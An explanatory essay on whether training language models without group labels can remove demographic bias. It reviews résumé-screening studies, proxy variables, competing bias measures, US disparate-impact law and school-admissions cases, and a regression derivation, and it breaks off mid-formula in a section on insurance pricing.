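# Whether identity-blind training can remove demographic bias from language models

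## What identity-blind training is and what bias it is meant to remove

Identity-blind training is an attempt to make a language model treat demographic groups fairly without using anyone's race, sex or other protected attribute. A language model is a program that learns from large collections of text to produce text, and employers now use such programs to sort job applicants. Ordinary writing is full of hints about the person it describes, so a model may still discriminate by race even if it never receives anyone's race directly. Whether blindness can remove bias despite those hints depends partly on experimental results and partly on what one means by bias.

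A hiring system can delete names before a model scores the résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) built a version of this for Singapore. They generated 100 résumés without names and made 40 variants of each by adding a few lines on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines signalled one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, while the work history and qualifications stayed the same. The models they tested identified ethnicity and gender from these lines with scores between 0.91 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers tended to rank highest and those with Indian and Malay markers lowest.

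The markers were deliberate stereotypes, and listing a robotics club may be evidence of skill, so these figures measure how models react to strong cues, not how often real applicants face discrimination. Skill probably doesn't fully explain the results, though. In a follow-up where the résumés differed only in the stated language, which none of the jobs required, all four models tested still chose the Chinese-associated version most often.

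Tan and colleagues worked with models that were already trained. Their result also matters for training because deleting names from training text leaves the same hints in it, and a model can learn from them.

### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and filter text, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. When the model predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task.

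Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using worked examples, human preferences or written rules. One common technique is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Another is rewarding the model for answers that people prefer. Researchers also fine-tune models for a single task, such as guessing an occupation from a biography. Many experiments on bias use such tasks because the answers can be scored as right or wrong.

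Each layer of a language model represents the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them to the next layer. These vectors are the model's internal representations. The model learns to produce them during training, and they can hold information that the text never states. For example, an analyst may be able to infer an ethnicity from the vectors for a résumé that mentions Tamil and classical Indian dance. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* that an attribute missing from the database may still be present in the model's representations.

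### Protected attributes, proxies and group labels

A protected attribute is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or national origin. A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute but isn't one itself. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper about lending written by an employee of the lender Upstart, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of proxies.

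Tan and colleagues found that some proxies work alone and others only in combination. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, could identify ethnicity from the language line alone but needed several lines to identify gender. Its gender score was 0.47 with languages only, about the same as with no markers. The score rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was added as well, and 0.98 when hobbies were also included. A proxy can also be rare and still revealing. Most women do not belong to a society for women engineers, but listing membership identifies someone as a woman.

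A proxy can also be something a human editor would not notice. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female names. They removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, but a simple classifier could still tell the male and female résumés apart because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. The difference between Turkish and German names left a much weaker trace.

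Proxies often also carry useful information. Sharma observes that length of credit history can stand in for age but also helps a lender judge an applicant. Deleting every proxy would therefore reduce accuracy, and in free text it is hard to say how much would have to be deleted.

A group label, which is different from both, records which demographic group a training example or person belongs to. Datasets for identity-blind training usually have no group labels but many proxies. Sometimes the developer chose to leave the labels out, but often the developer had no choice. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites privacy law, US lending rules that limit what creditors may collect, and people who decline to answer.

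### Three meanings of demographic bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least three measurable things, and a method that removes one can leave the others alone.

In a name-swap test, the tester changes only the name or another identity cue in an input and checks whether the model's output changes. A model fails if it favors either group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked each of 14 models whether to offer phone interviews to candidates in 24,024 matched pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) favored Black names by 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no detectable difference.

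The bias a test finds depends on which details it changes and which output it measures. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording ("technical" for a man, "understanding" for a woman). Five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in all ten cases, by about 1 to 3 percent. The lists of jobs they recommended showed little gender skew, so an audit of those lists alone would have missed the salary gap. When the researchers held the wording constant on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

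A group gap is a difference between groups in error rate, score or selection rate. To measure it, the tester runs the model on real or realistic cases, without editing the inputs, and compares the results across groups. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the usual measures. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in each group, so that qualified people have the same chance of being selected. Equalized odds also requires the same false-positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people selected. A third measure divides one group's selection rate by another's, and US employment regulators use that ratio in their four-fifths rule. The ratio does not account for qualifications, so it can flag a gap that reflects a real difference between two pools of applicants.

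A model can pass the name-swap test while selecting one group more often than another, and closing that gap can make it fail the test. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job, and the model selects everyone who mentions a robotics club, which 40 of the men and 10 of the women do. Changing the names on the résumés doesn't change who is selected, so the model passes the name-swap test even though it selects men at four times the rate of women. If an engineer then adds a bonus for female names large enough that 40 women are selected too, the selection rates become equal, but the model fails the test because the same résumé scores differently under a different name.

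Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found the first of these patterns in real data. Using a dataset of nearly 400,000 online biographies, they trained a simple model, which gives each word its own weight, to predict which of 28 occupations a person held. After training, they set the weights of all explicitly gendered words to zero. The name-swap gap fell to zero for every occupation because the model now treated the two versions of a biography identically. But for most occupations, the remaining words still led the model to classify men and women correctly at different rates.

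They also fine-tuned two small neural language models. For a few occupations, including DJ and pastor, the two measures disagreed even about which gender the model favored. Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the biographies with the gender terms swapped, improved results on the swap test but did little to reduce the group gap. The models are old and the task is narrow, but the zero-weight result does not depend on either, because any model that ignores the swapped words will pass a test that swaps only those words.

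The third meaning is a stereotyped association, a link inside the model between a group and some trait or status. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured such links with Chilean surnames, which strongly signal social class. Eight models divided 100 probability points among possible outcomes, such as the prestige of the university that a person with a given surname attended. Seven of them gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and in Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. The same models then scored matched applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five of the eight, including Gemini, an elite surname had practically no effect, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not reliably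 show larger effects on decisions, though a correlation across eight models is a rough estimate, and findings about class in Chile may not apply to race or sex elsewhere.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some earlier studies found little connection between a model's associations and its later behavior, while others found a stronger one, particularly when models generate text such as summaries. It would therefore be unsafe to treat weaker associations as evidence of fairer decisions without measuring the decisions.

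### Where group information can enter

Whether a method counts as "blind" depends on when its developers use information about groups. They could use it when they build the data, define the training objective, choose among finished models, or test a model.

When building the training data, a developer can swap "he" for "she" or balance the number of women and men in each occupation. A developer can also add a penalty for treating groups differently to the training objective, the quantity that training reduces. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes one such penalty. The model receives several prompts that differ only in a demographic term, and the penalty measures how far its predicted next words for each prompt are from the average over all of them. The penalty is zero only when the predictions are the same for every group.

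The third place, model selection, is easier to overlook. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a batch of examples held back for this comparison. If "best" means best for the worst-served group, someone has to know who belongs to that group.

A strictly blind method uses no information about groups in the data, the training or the choice of the final version. In *BLIND*, for example, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) train a second model alongside the main one to predict whether the main model will get an example right. They reason that if the second model can do this without knowing the task, the example probably contains a shortcut, so they give it less weight. They also choose the final version without group labels, taking the strongest setting that keeps accuracy above 95 percent of the best achieved. They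 use group labels only to test the result.

A label-free method needs no group label for each training example but still uses some group information. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), for example, a developer uses no group labels to train a model, find the examples it got wrong, and train a second model that gives those examples more weight. But the paper reports that accuracy for the worst-served group drops sharply if the developer picks the settings by average accuracy, so the developer still needs a validation set with group labels. The method in *What's in a Name?* (2019) uses group information during training, by discouraging an occupation classifier from making predictions that correlate with a numerical representation of the person's name. Names already carry information about gender, so nobody has to record it.

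Group-aware methods use group labels or deliberately swap identity terms during training. They include counterfactual data augmentation and the penalty on differing predictions.

Some methods are hard to classify as strictly blind or only label-free. Deleting "he", "she" and "Mrs." from the training text is label-free but not strictly blind, because somebody had to draw up the list of gendered words. A filter that removed every personal name without regard to group would have a better claim to being blind. Shao and colleagues erase from a model's vectors whatever varies with users' "About Me" texts on the Stack Exchange forums. They use the protected attributes only for evaluation and for comparison with methods that use labels. Their method is best counted as label-free rather than strictly blind, because they chose those texts for what people reveal in them about their background.

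Testing for group bias requires group information, whatever the method. A name-swap test needs lists of names by group, and measuring a group gap requires knowing, or at least estimating, who is in which group. Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that without these labels, an audit cannot determine who benefited and who was harmed. A developer can test a strictly blind model and keep it blind, as long as the results don't lead to any changes in the model. This is hard in practice. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If one of those specifications is a small group gap, the test becomes part of how they choose the model.

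### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer demands more experience from women than from men for the same job. Disparate impact means an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. It can come from a facially neutral rule, which is one whose wording does not mention a protected attribute.

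A failed name-swap test looks more like disparate treatment, and a gap in selection rates looks more like disparate impact, but neither is enough to settle a legal claim. Proxies make the distinction even less clear. In lending, Sharma writes, people generally take disparate treatment to include decisions based on proxies, so a model that never receives an applicant's race could still raise the issue by relying on surnames. Training with group labels raises a different concern because the developer is using the protected attribute itself, even if only to shrink a gap. A strictly blind method avoids that concern but may leave the gap unchanged.

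## What US courts and agencies accept as a neutral alternative

US courts have not settled whether a rule that never mentions race is still neutral if someone chose it for its effect on racial make-up. A strictly blind method may therefore be open to a charge of disparate treatment if a developer chose it to shrink a racial gap, even though nobody uses the protected attribute.

The dispute became more pressing in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Institutions that want diverse classes have since turned to race-neutral alternatives, which replace policies that classify people by race with facially neutral ones. The leading cases concern selective public schools. Typically a school board drops an entrance exam or favors certain neighborhoods, more Black and Hispanic students get in, and parents of Asian American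 or white students sue.

Those parents rely on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds governments. Private employers are instead subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, one of the laws at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software. The school cases therefore don't directly govern a company that trains a language model, but the federal government now interprets Title VII in light of the same constitutional principles.

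### From Griggs to the 2023 admissions ruling

Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

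Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers who want to narrow the doctrine, describes how a claim now proceeds. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. Employers thus have a legal reason to look for neutral rules that produce less racial disparity.

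The Constitution is less demanding. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another; a challenger must show a discriminatory purpose. Officials seldom announce one, so *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lists the kinds of evidence from which a court can infer it: the size of the racial effect, the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. If a challenger proves discriminatory purpose, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without it.

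*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) defined discriminatory purpose more precisely. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil-service jobs, and nearly all veterans were men. Legislators knew that this would disadvantage women, but the Court held that such knowledge did not establish discriminatory purpose. They must have acted at least partly "because of" the effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. By this standard, a school board that adopts a lottery to save money has no discriminatory purpose, even if it foresees a change in racial makeup. A board that adopts the lottery to bring about that change is a harder case, because it acts to produce a racial effect but may honestly say that it wants to let some students in, not to keep others out.

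In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer's attempt to avoid one kind of discrimination claim led to another. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because white candidates had outperformed the others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had none. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It did not decide whether the Constitution ever permits an employer to treat people differently by race to avoid a disparate-impact claim.

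Six years later, in the *Inclusive Communities* case, the Court extended disparate-impact liability to housing and set limits on it. The plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists, and the defendant gets some leeway to explain the policy. The Court feared that without such limits, defendants would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. It also said that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and that mere awareness of race does not by itself invalidate the effort. The Office of Legal Counsel's history of the doctrine omits this passage and the one in *Ricci* about designing a test.

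*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023) concerned universities that considered each applicant's race. The majority warned them not to rebuild the same system through application essays "or other means", and repeated an old principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". It did not say whether choosing a neutral policy for its racial effect counts as doing so indirectly. In a separate opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that governments and universities may still act against the effects of past discrimination without classifying people by race.

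### How the appeals courts split

The first major appeals ruling in the dispute over selective schools was the Fourth Circuit's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), which concerned Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology ("TJ") in Virginia. Until 2020, applicants needed a B average and a course in algebra, and then took three standardized tests. The highest-ranked applicants took a fourth exam and submitted teacher recommendations, according to Justice Samuel Alito's dissent when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The new policy set aside places for students from each middle school in the district.

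JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School* gives the admissions figures on which the case depended. Asian American students had been receiving between 65 and 75 percent of offers. Under the new policy they received 54.36 percent, which was still more than their share of the applicant pool, slightly less than half.

The district court compared admissions figures before and after the policy took effect and ruled against the school board in February 2022. The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one (Education Week, 2023). It compared success rates among applicants and concluded that the policy "visits no racially disparate impact on Asian American students" (quoted in DCist's *Appeals Court TJ High School Admissions Policy Not Discriminatory Against Asian Students*). The majority reasoned that judging a policy by the previous year's figures would turn those figures into a permanent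 quota. It also found no intent to harm Asian American applicants.

The evidence of motive was much uglier in Boston. The city filled its three exam schools through a citywide competition until 2021, when it began distributing places across zip codes under a plan that included a socioeconomic measure. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026), which brought the Maryland case described below to the Supreme Court, cites a trial judge's finding that three of the seven school committee members harbored racial animus. *Brief in Opposition* (Barley, Sagar and McKay, 2026), the Maryland school system's reply, says the Boston committee's chairperson mocked Asian names during a public hearing.

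The First Circuit still upheld the plan. In an early ruling, it saw no likely reason to bar a school system from preferring valid neutral criteria that reduce racial underrepresentation (Education Week, 2021). Its final decision in 2023 rested on the lack of disparate impact, since white and Asian American students still won more than their proportionate share of places. Judge William Kayatta added that there is "nothing constitutionally impermissible" about a facially neutral plan having racial diversity as a goal (Courthouse News, *Boston's racial balancing of elite public schools upheld by First Circuit*).

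The Second Circuit ruled the other way in 2024. New York City had changed a special route into its most competitive high schools so that eligibility depended partly on the economic status of an applicant's community. The court allowed a suit challenging the change to continue, even though the number of Asian American students admitted rose in some years. It reasoned that a student shut out of the reserved places for a racial reason is injured even if other students of the same race did well.

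The Third Circuit decided *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia* on February 2, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Hardiman. Philadelphia had overhauled admissions to four selective high schools in October 2021. It kept a pandemic suspension of standardized testing, ended interviews and recommendations, and introduced an essay scored by software that did not evaluate content. Applicants needed A's and B's and 95 percent attendance. Qualified applicants from six zip codes got into any of the four schools they applied to, and all other qualified applicants entered a lottery for the remaining places.

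Five of the six zip codes were between 65 and 95 percent Black and Hispanic. In the sixth, white residents were the largest group. Asian Americans made up between 1.15 and 5.7 percent of the population in each zip code, compared with 10 percent in the school district.

Tonya Wolford, whose office picked the zip codes, swore that it had looked only at which ones sent the fewest ninth-graders to the four schools. If so, the procedure was strictly blind, since it used no racial data. Hardiman answered that Wolford had explained how the district chose the zip codes, but not why it wanted a zip-code preference. There was other evidence of the district's reasons. It had published a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of eighth-graders qualified for selective schools from 33.8 percent to at least 52 percent by August 2026, as progress toward proportionality. It announced the new admissions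 policy as part of its commitment to "antiracism and equity", and its chief of equity testified that race was "always a part of the conversation". The same reasoning could matter for blind training, because a procedure can serve a racial target without using racial data.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the effect. The district said students of each race won places roughly in proportion to their share of qualified applicants. But the policy had changed who counted as qualified. At one school, Palumbo, the Black share of qualified applicants rose from 11 to 24 percent in a year and the Hispanic share from 6 to 15 percent, while the Asian share fell from 38 to 28 percent and the white share from 40 to 26 percent. A comparison that began with the new pool would miss these changes. Hardiman concluded that before-and-after figures can be evidence of impact, as can harm to an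 individual applicant. The court explicitly rejected the approach of the First and Fourth Circuits.

The district court had ruled for the Philadelphia school district without a trial. The Third Circuit held only that a reasonable factfinder could find from the record that the policy had a discriminatory purpose and impact, but could also accept the school district's explanation. If the parents prove both purpose and impact, the policy will face strict scrutiny, which few race-based policies survive. The school district would have to show a compelling reason for the policy and that the policy closely fits that reason. If the parents fail to prove both, the policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate goal.

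The Third Circuit considered itself bound by precedent to require proof of both discriminatory purpose and impact. Judge Hardiman noted that the Seventh and Eighth Circuits treat discriminatory purpose as sufficient, and hinted that the Supreme Court's opinions support that rule. Courts therefore disagree about whether a challenger must prove impact, and about what counts as impact.

### The Montgomery County case

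The Supreme Court declined to hear the Virginia case in February 2024 and the Boston case that December. Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented both times. In a statement in the Boston case, *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence Corp. v. The School Committee* (2024), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that declining to hear a case does not necessarily mean that the Court agrees with the lower court's ruling.

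On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to hear a third case, about four selective middle-school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. In 2016, consultants hired by the county reported that Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented in the programs. The county then began comparing students' test scores with those of students at schools with similar poverty levels, and considered whether a student already had high-performing classmates at the local school. According to Roper and colleagues, the Asian American share of students invited to one program fell from 45.6 percent to 31.5 percent. A parents' group sued in 2020, and the trial judge at first let the case proceed.

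By then the pandemic had made the in-person exam impractical, and the county had switched to a lottery. Students qualify by scoring in the 85th percentile or better, but the county still adjusts the percentiles for school poverty. The parents calculated that to enter the lottery for the science programs, a student from one of the lowest-poverty schools had to score at the 93rd percentile districtwide in mathematics, while one from the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. Asian American students are concentrated at the low-poverty schools. Barley and colleagues reply that the draw itself is random and colorblind, and that in its first year the Asian American share fell at two of the programs and rose at the other two.

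The trial judge dismissed the challenge to the lottery on two grounds: the parents had not shown impact relative to the applicant pool, and they had not plausibly alleged that the county adopted the lottery for a discriminatory purpose. The Fourth Circuit affirmed on the first ground alone, one day after the Philadelphia ruling.

The Supreme Court will decide whether challengers must show an aggregate disparate impact on the targeted group "relative to its share of the applicant pool", according to the question quoted by the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*. (Somin's wife represented the parents in the Virginia case.) The Maryland parents had asked the broader question of whether they must show a disparate impact at all before a court considers evidence of intent.

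A win for the parents could revive their suit without settling what counts as a discriminatory purpose. Roper and colleagues told the justices that the Court need not examine intent. A win for the county on this question would leave much more room for neutral policies, at least where every group still receives places in proportion to its share of applicants. The justices could also rule more broadly than the question requires.

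The case is still pending. In October, ABC News reported that argument was expected in the coming months (*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). In mid-November, the Equal Protection Project, an advocacy group that sides with the parents, was still looking for a lawyer to write a supporting brief (Riordan, *EPP Seeking SCOTUS Amicus Brief Counsel In School Discrimination Case*, 2026).

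Even if the parents win, a racial purpose may be hard to prove. Barley and colleagues point to *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), a challenge to the end of Haitians' temporary protection from deportation. Although officials had openly insulted Haiti and Haitians, the Court held that the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive, because the administration's general stance on immigration was a strong race-neutral explanation. The county gives the pandemic as its race-neutral reason for the lottery. But courts often defer to the executive on immigration, and a school board may not receive the same deference.

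### Alternative maps after Callais

The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 29, 2026) concerns voting districts, but it contains unusually specific rules about what a neutral alternative must look like. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's 2022 congressional map probably violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked an additional majority-Black district. The state drew a new map with such a district, and other voters challenged that map as a racial gerrymander. The justices struck it down by six votes to three. They also held that Section 2 of the Act creates liability only when circumstances give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

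Plaintiffs in these cases usually show the court an illustrative map to prove that the state could have drawn its districts differently. Before *Callais*, many drew one with the number of majority-minority districts they wanted. Under *Callais*, they may not use race as a criterion in drawing the map, and it must meet all of the state's legitimate aims, including its political goals, as well as the state's own map does. The Supreme Court reasoned that this demand is fair because plaintiffs can now use computers to "easily identify" a map that achieves the state's aims with greater racial balance, if such a map is possible.

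An acceptable alternative map may be hard to find. Software can draw thousands of maps, but each additional aim rules some of them out. In states where Black voters mostly support one party, a legislature may want to help the other party. The state doesn't have to give up that aim, even though it may exclude nearly every map with better racial balance.

Even if mapmakers ignore race while drawing, someone still has to consult racial data afterwards to learn which maps are more balanced. A developer does much the same thing by training many models without group labels and then using labels to find the one with the smallest group gap. But *Callais* sets rules for evidence in voting cases, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to choose a hiring model this way.

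### The executive branch's position

In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance for organizations that receive federal money. The department warned that a neutral criterion becomes an unlawful proxy if an organization selects it because it correlates with race, or uses it to advantage a racial group. One example was recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition. The department described its recommendations as non-binding.

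The Office of Legal Counsel went further in a June 9, 2026, opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office wrote that actions taken to alter racial balance, even facially neutral ones, intentionally discriminate against the group whose share shrinks. Under this reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect practices that probably conceal an intent to discriminate.

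The opinion would make impact claims much harder to win. An employer would need only a rational business reason for a practice, and aptitude tests, SAT scores, graduation requirements and blind auditions would be presumed job-related. The worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, then identify an equally effective alternative that imposes no greater cost or burden. The opinion also declares unlawful much of the EEOC's guidance on testing and affirmative action, including its detailed requirements for validating hiring tests.

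Suppose an employer finds two tests that are equally good and cost the same, but one has a smaller racial gap. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, refusing that test can support an inference of discrimination. But an employer who switches to it because of the smaller gap seems to be altering racial balance on purpose, which the Office also calls discrimination. The Office does not explain how the employer should resolve this conflict.

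Federal agencies have also cut back their enforcement against disparate impact. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. That December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, because it concluded that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination.

None of these executive documents binds a court. Agencies treat the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as authoritative, but a judge can reject them. Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provision it added to Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue under it. Courts must follow the Supreme Court's decisions and, within each circuit, the published decisions of its appeals court. Until the Supreme Court rules in the Montgomery County case, a zip-code preference therefore faces a different test in Philadelphia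 than in Boston. The Fourth Circuit's decision in that case is unpublished and sets no precedent, although its decision in *Coalition for TJ* does. Alito's dissents are not binding, but three justices have now expressed concern about the First Circuit's analysis, and Hardiman relied on their views.

### Whether motive should matter

The best argument that motive can invalidate a neutral rule uses a hypothetical hostile school board. Suppose Black students are 15 percent of the applicants to a selective school and win 30 percent of its places. The board thinks this is too many and designs a neutral rule that cuts their share to 20 percent. Their share of places still exceeds their share of applicants, so by that measure they have suffered no disparate impact, and the board could win even if it had publicly announced its aim. Judge Allison Rushing made this objection in her dissent from the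 Fourth Circuit's Virginia ruling. On this argument, if the hostile board should lose, so should a board that does the same to Asian American students in the name of balance.

When places are scarce, this objection still applies even if the policy is meant to help one group. Hardiman calls selective admissions a "zero-sum game", in which every student admitted means another rejected. Equal protection belongs to individuals, so an applicant rejected for a racial reason has a complaint even if others of the same race did well.

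Under Philadelphia's previous system, some students who fell short of the minimum requirements were admitted because of family ties to the school or "who you know", according to testimony in the case. Defenders of neutral policies argue that nobody has a right to keep an advantage of that kind. If a board removes it, the students who benefited will lose places, and some racial groups may lose more than others. On this view, calling the loss discrimination assumes, without argument, that the old result was fair. The law professor Deborah Hellman defends the constitutionality of neutral policies in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024).

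A neutral rule also differs from a racial preference in how it treats individuals. A qualified white student in one of Philadelphia's six zip codes got in automatically, while a qualified Black student across the boundary had to enter the lottery. Hardiman replied that every facially neutral rule treats people alike once it is in place, so that equal treatment doesn't show why officials adopted it. His reply is good if the zip codes were a substitute for race, but weaker if officials wanted to reach neighborhoods that the schools had long failed to serve and would have done so whoever lived there.

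*Griggs* is the hardest case for the view that any racial motive taints a rule. If Duke Power had dropped its intelligence test because the test excluded Black workers and did not predict job performance, its motive would have been partly racial. Yet the Court required the company to do this, and it is difficult to see how the company would have wronged white applicants.

Much therefore depends on whether the old rule had a defect apart from its racial results. A test that predicts nothing could be dropped for that reason even if every group scored the same. But if officials drop a test that predicts performance well only because they dislike the racial make-up of those who pass, their motive is entirely racial. *Arlington Heights* allows for this difference by letting a government show that it would have made the same decision without the racial motive. Philadelphia did not raise that defense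 before the Third Circuit.

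## What theory says a learner can do without group labels

A blind method is of little use unless it reduces bias, whether or not courts accept it as neutral. Theory can partly show whether it does, because in a simple statistical model we can calculate exactly what happens when a developer withholds a protected attribute. The results apply to prediction in general, including both a language model that scores résumés and a lender's formula.

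### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Suppose a company trains a model to predict the ratings that managers gave past employees. Half the employees belong to group G, and the two halves are equally skilled. The managers were prejudiced against G, so each rating equals the employee's skill, minus 0.5 for members of G. The model receives each employee's score on a work sample, which measures skill accurately, and one proxy for group membership, such as belonging to a certain club. The proxy is unrelated to skill, but 80 percent of G have it, compared with 20 percent of the others.

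If the model also receives group membership, linear regression recovers the managers' behavior exactly. It gives skill a weight of 1, membership in G a weight of -0.5, and the proxy a weight of zero. If the developer deletes group membership, the regression gives the proxy a weight of -0.3 instead. Of the people with the proxy, 80 percent belong to G, so their ratings fall short of their skill by 0.4 on average. Of the people without it, 20 percent belong to G, and the average shortfall is 0.1. The proxy's new weight accounts for the difference.

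That weight lowers predictions for members of G by an average of 0.24 points, since 80 percent of them have the proxy, and for everyone else by an average of 0.06. Deleting the attribute therefore cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.18. It also creates a new unfairness between individuals, because someone outside G who has the proxy now gets a lower prediction than an equally skilled member of G who lacks it.

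The size of the remaining gap follows a general rule:

remaining gap = original bias × R²

R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. The derivation codes membership as 1 for people in G and 0 for everyone else. A regression without access to membership in effect subtracts 0.5 times its least-squares estimate of membership, based on the inputs, from each prediction. The gap is then 0.5 times the difference between the two groups' average estimates. That difference equals the covariance between estimated and true membership, divided by the variance of true membership. Because a least-squares estimate is uncorrelated with its own errors, the covariance equals the variance of the estimate, so the difference is the ratio of the two variances, which is R². In the example, the correlation between the proxy and membership is 0.6, so R² is 0.36 and the remaining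 gap is 0.18.

As proxies accumulate, the gap grows back toward its original size. Suppose the model receives several proxies, each with the same frequency in each group as the first and independent of the others within each group. The gap is 0.26 with two proxies, 0.37 with five, 0.42 with ten and 0.48 with fifty.

The rule also holds for a neural network that minimizes squared error, if R² refers to the best possible estimate of membership rather than the best linear one. It assumes that the prejudice penalizes every member of G equally and that the groups are equally skilled, and real data will satisfy neither condition exactly. Still, ordinary text contains many more than ten weak proxies. With inputs as revealing as the résumé lines that Tan and colleagues wrote, deleting the attribute would leave nearly all of the bias.

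If the other inputs reveal membership completely, R² is 1 and deleting the group label achieves nothing. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, a problem that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Deleting the proxies as well is rarely practical. According to *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, nearly all the inputs that algorithms use are correlated with race, so a developer who removed them all would have almost nothing left. In a simulation based on real mortgage data, *Big Data and Discrimination* found that removing only some of a lender's inputs could have little effect on disparities and could even widen the gaps in price.

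### Using the attribute in training but not in prediction

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a correction that uses group membership to remove its influence. The developer includes membership when training the model, so that the weight on membership captures the prejudice instead of the weight on the proxy. When making predictions, the developer gives everyone the same value for membership, the population average. In the example, the proxy gets a weight of zero and everyone loses 0.25 points, so the gap disappears and the model ranks people purely by skill. Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers, and report that it removes proxy effects while preserving accuracy better than banning the contentious variables.

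Insurance researchers have written the same idea as a formula. Let μ(x, d) be the expected loss for a customer with ordinary characteristics x and protected trait d. A price that ignores the trait is

blind price = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d given x)

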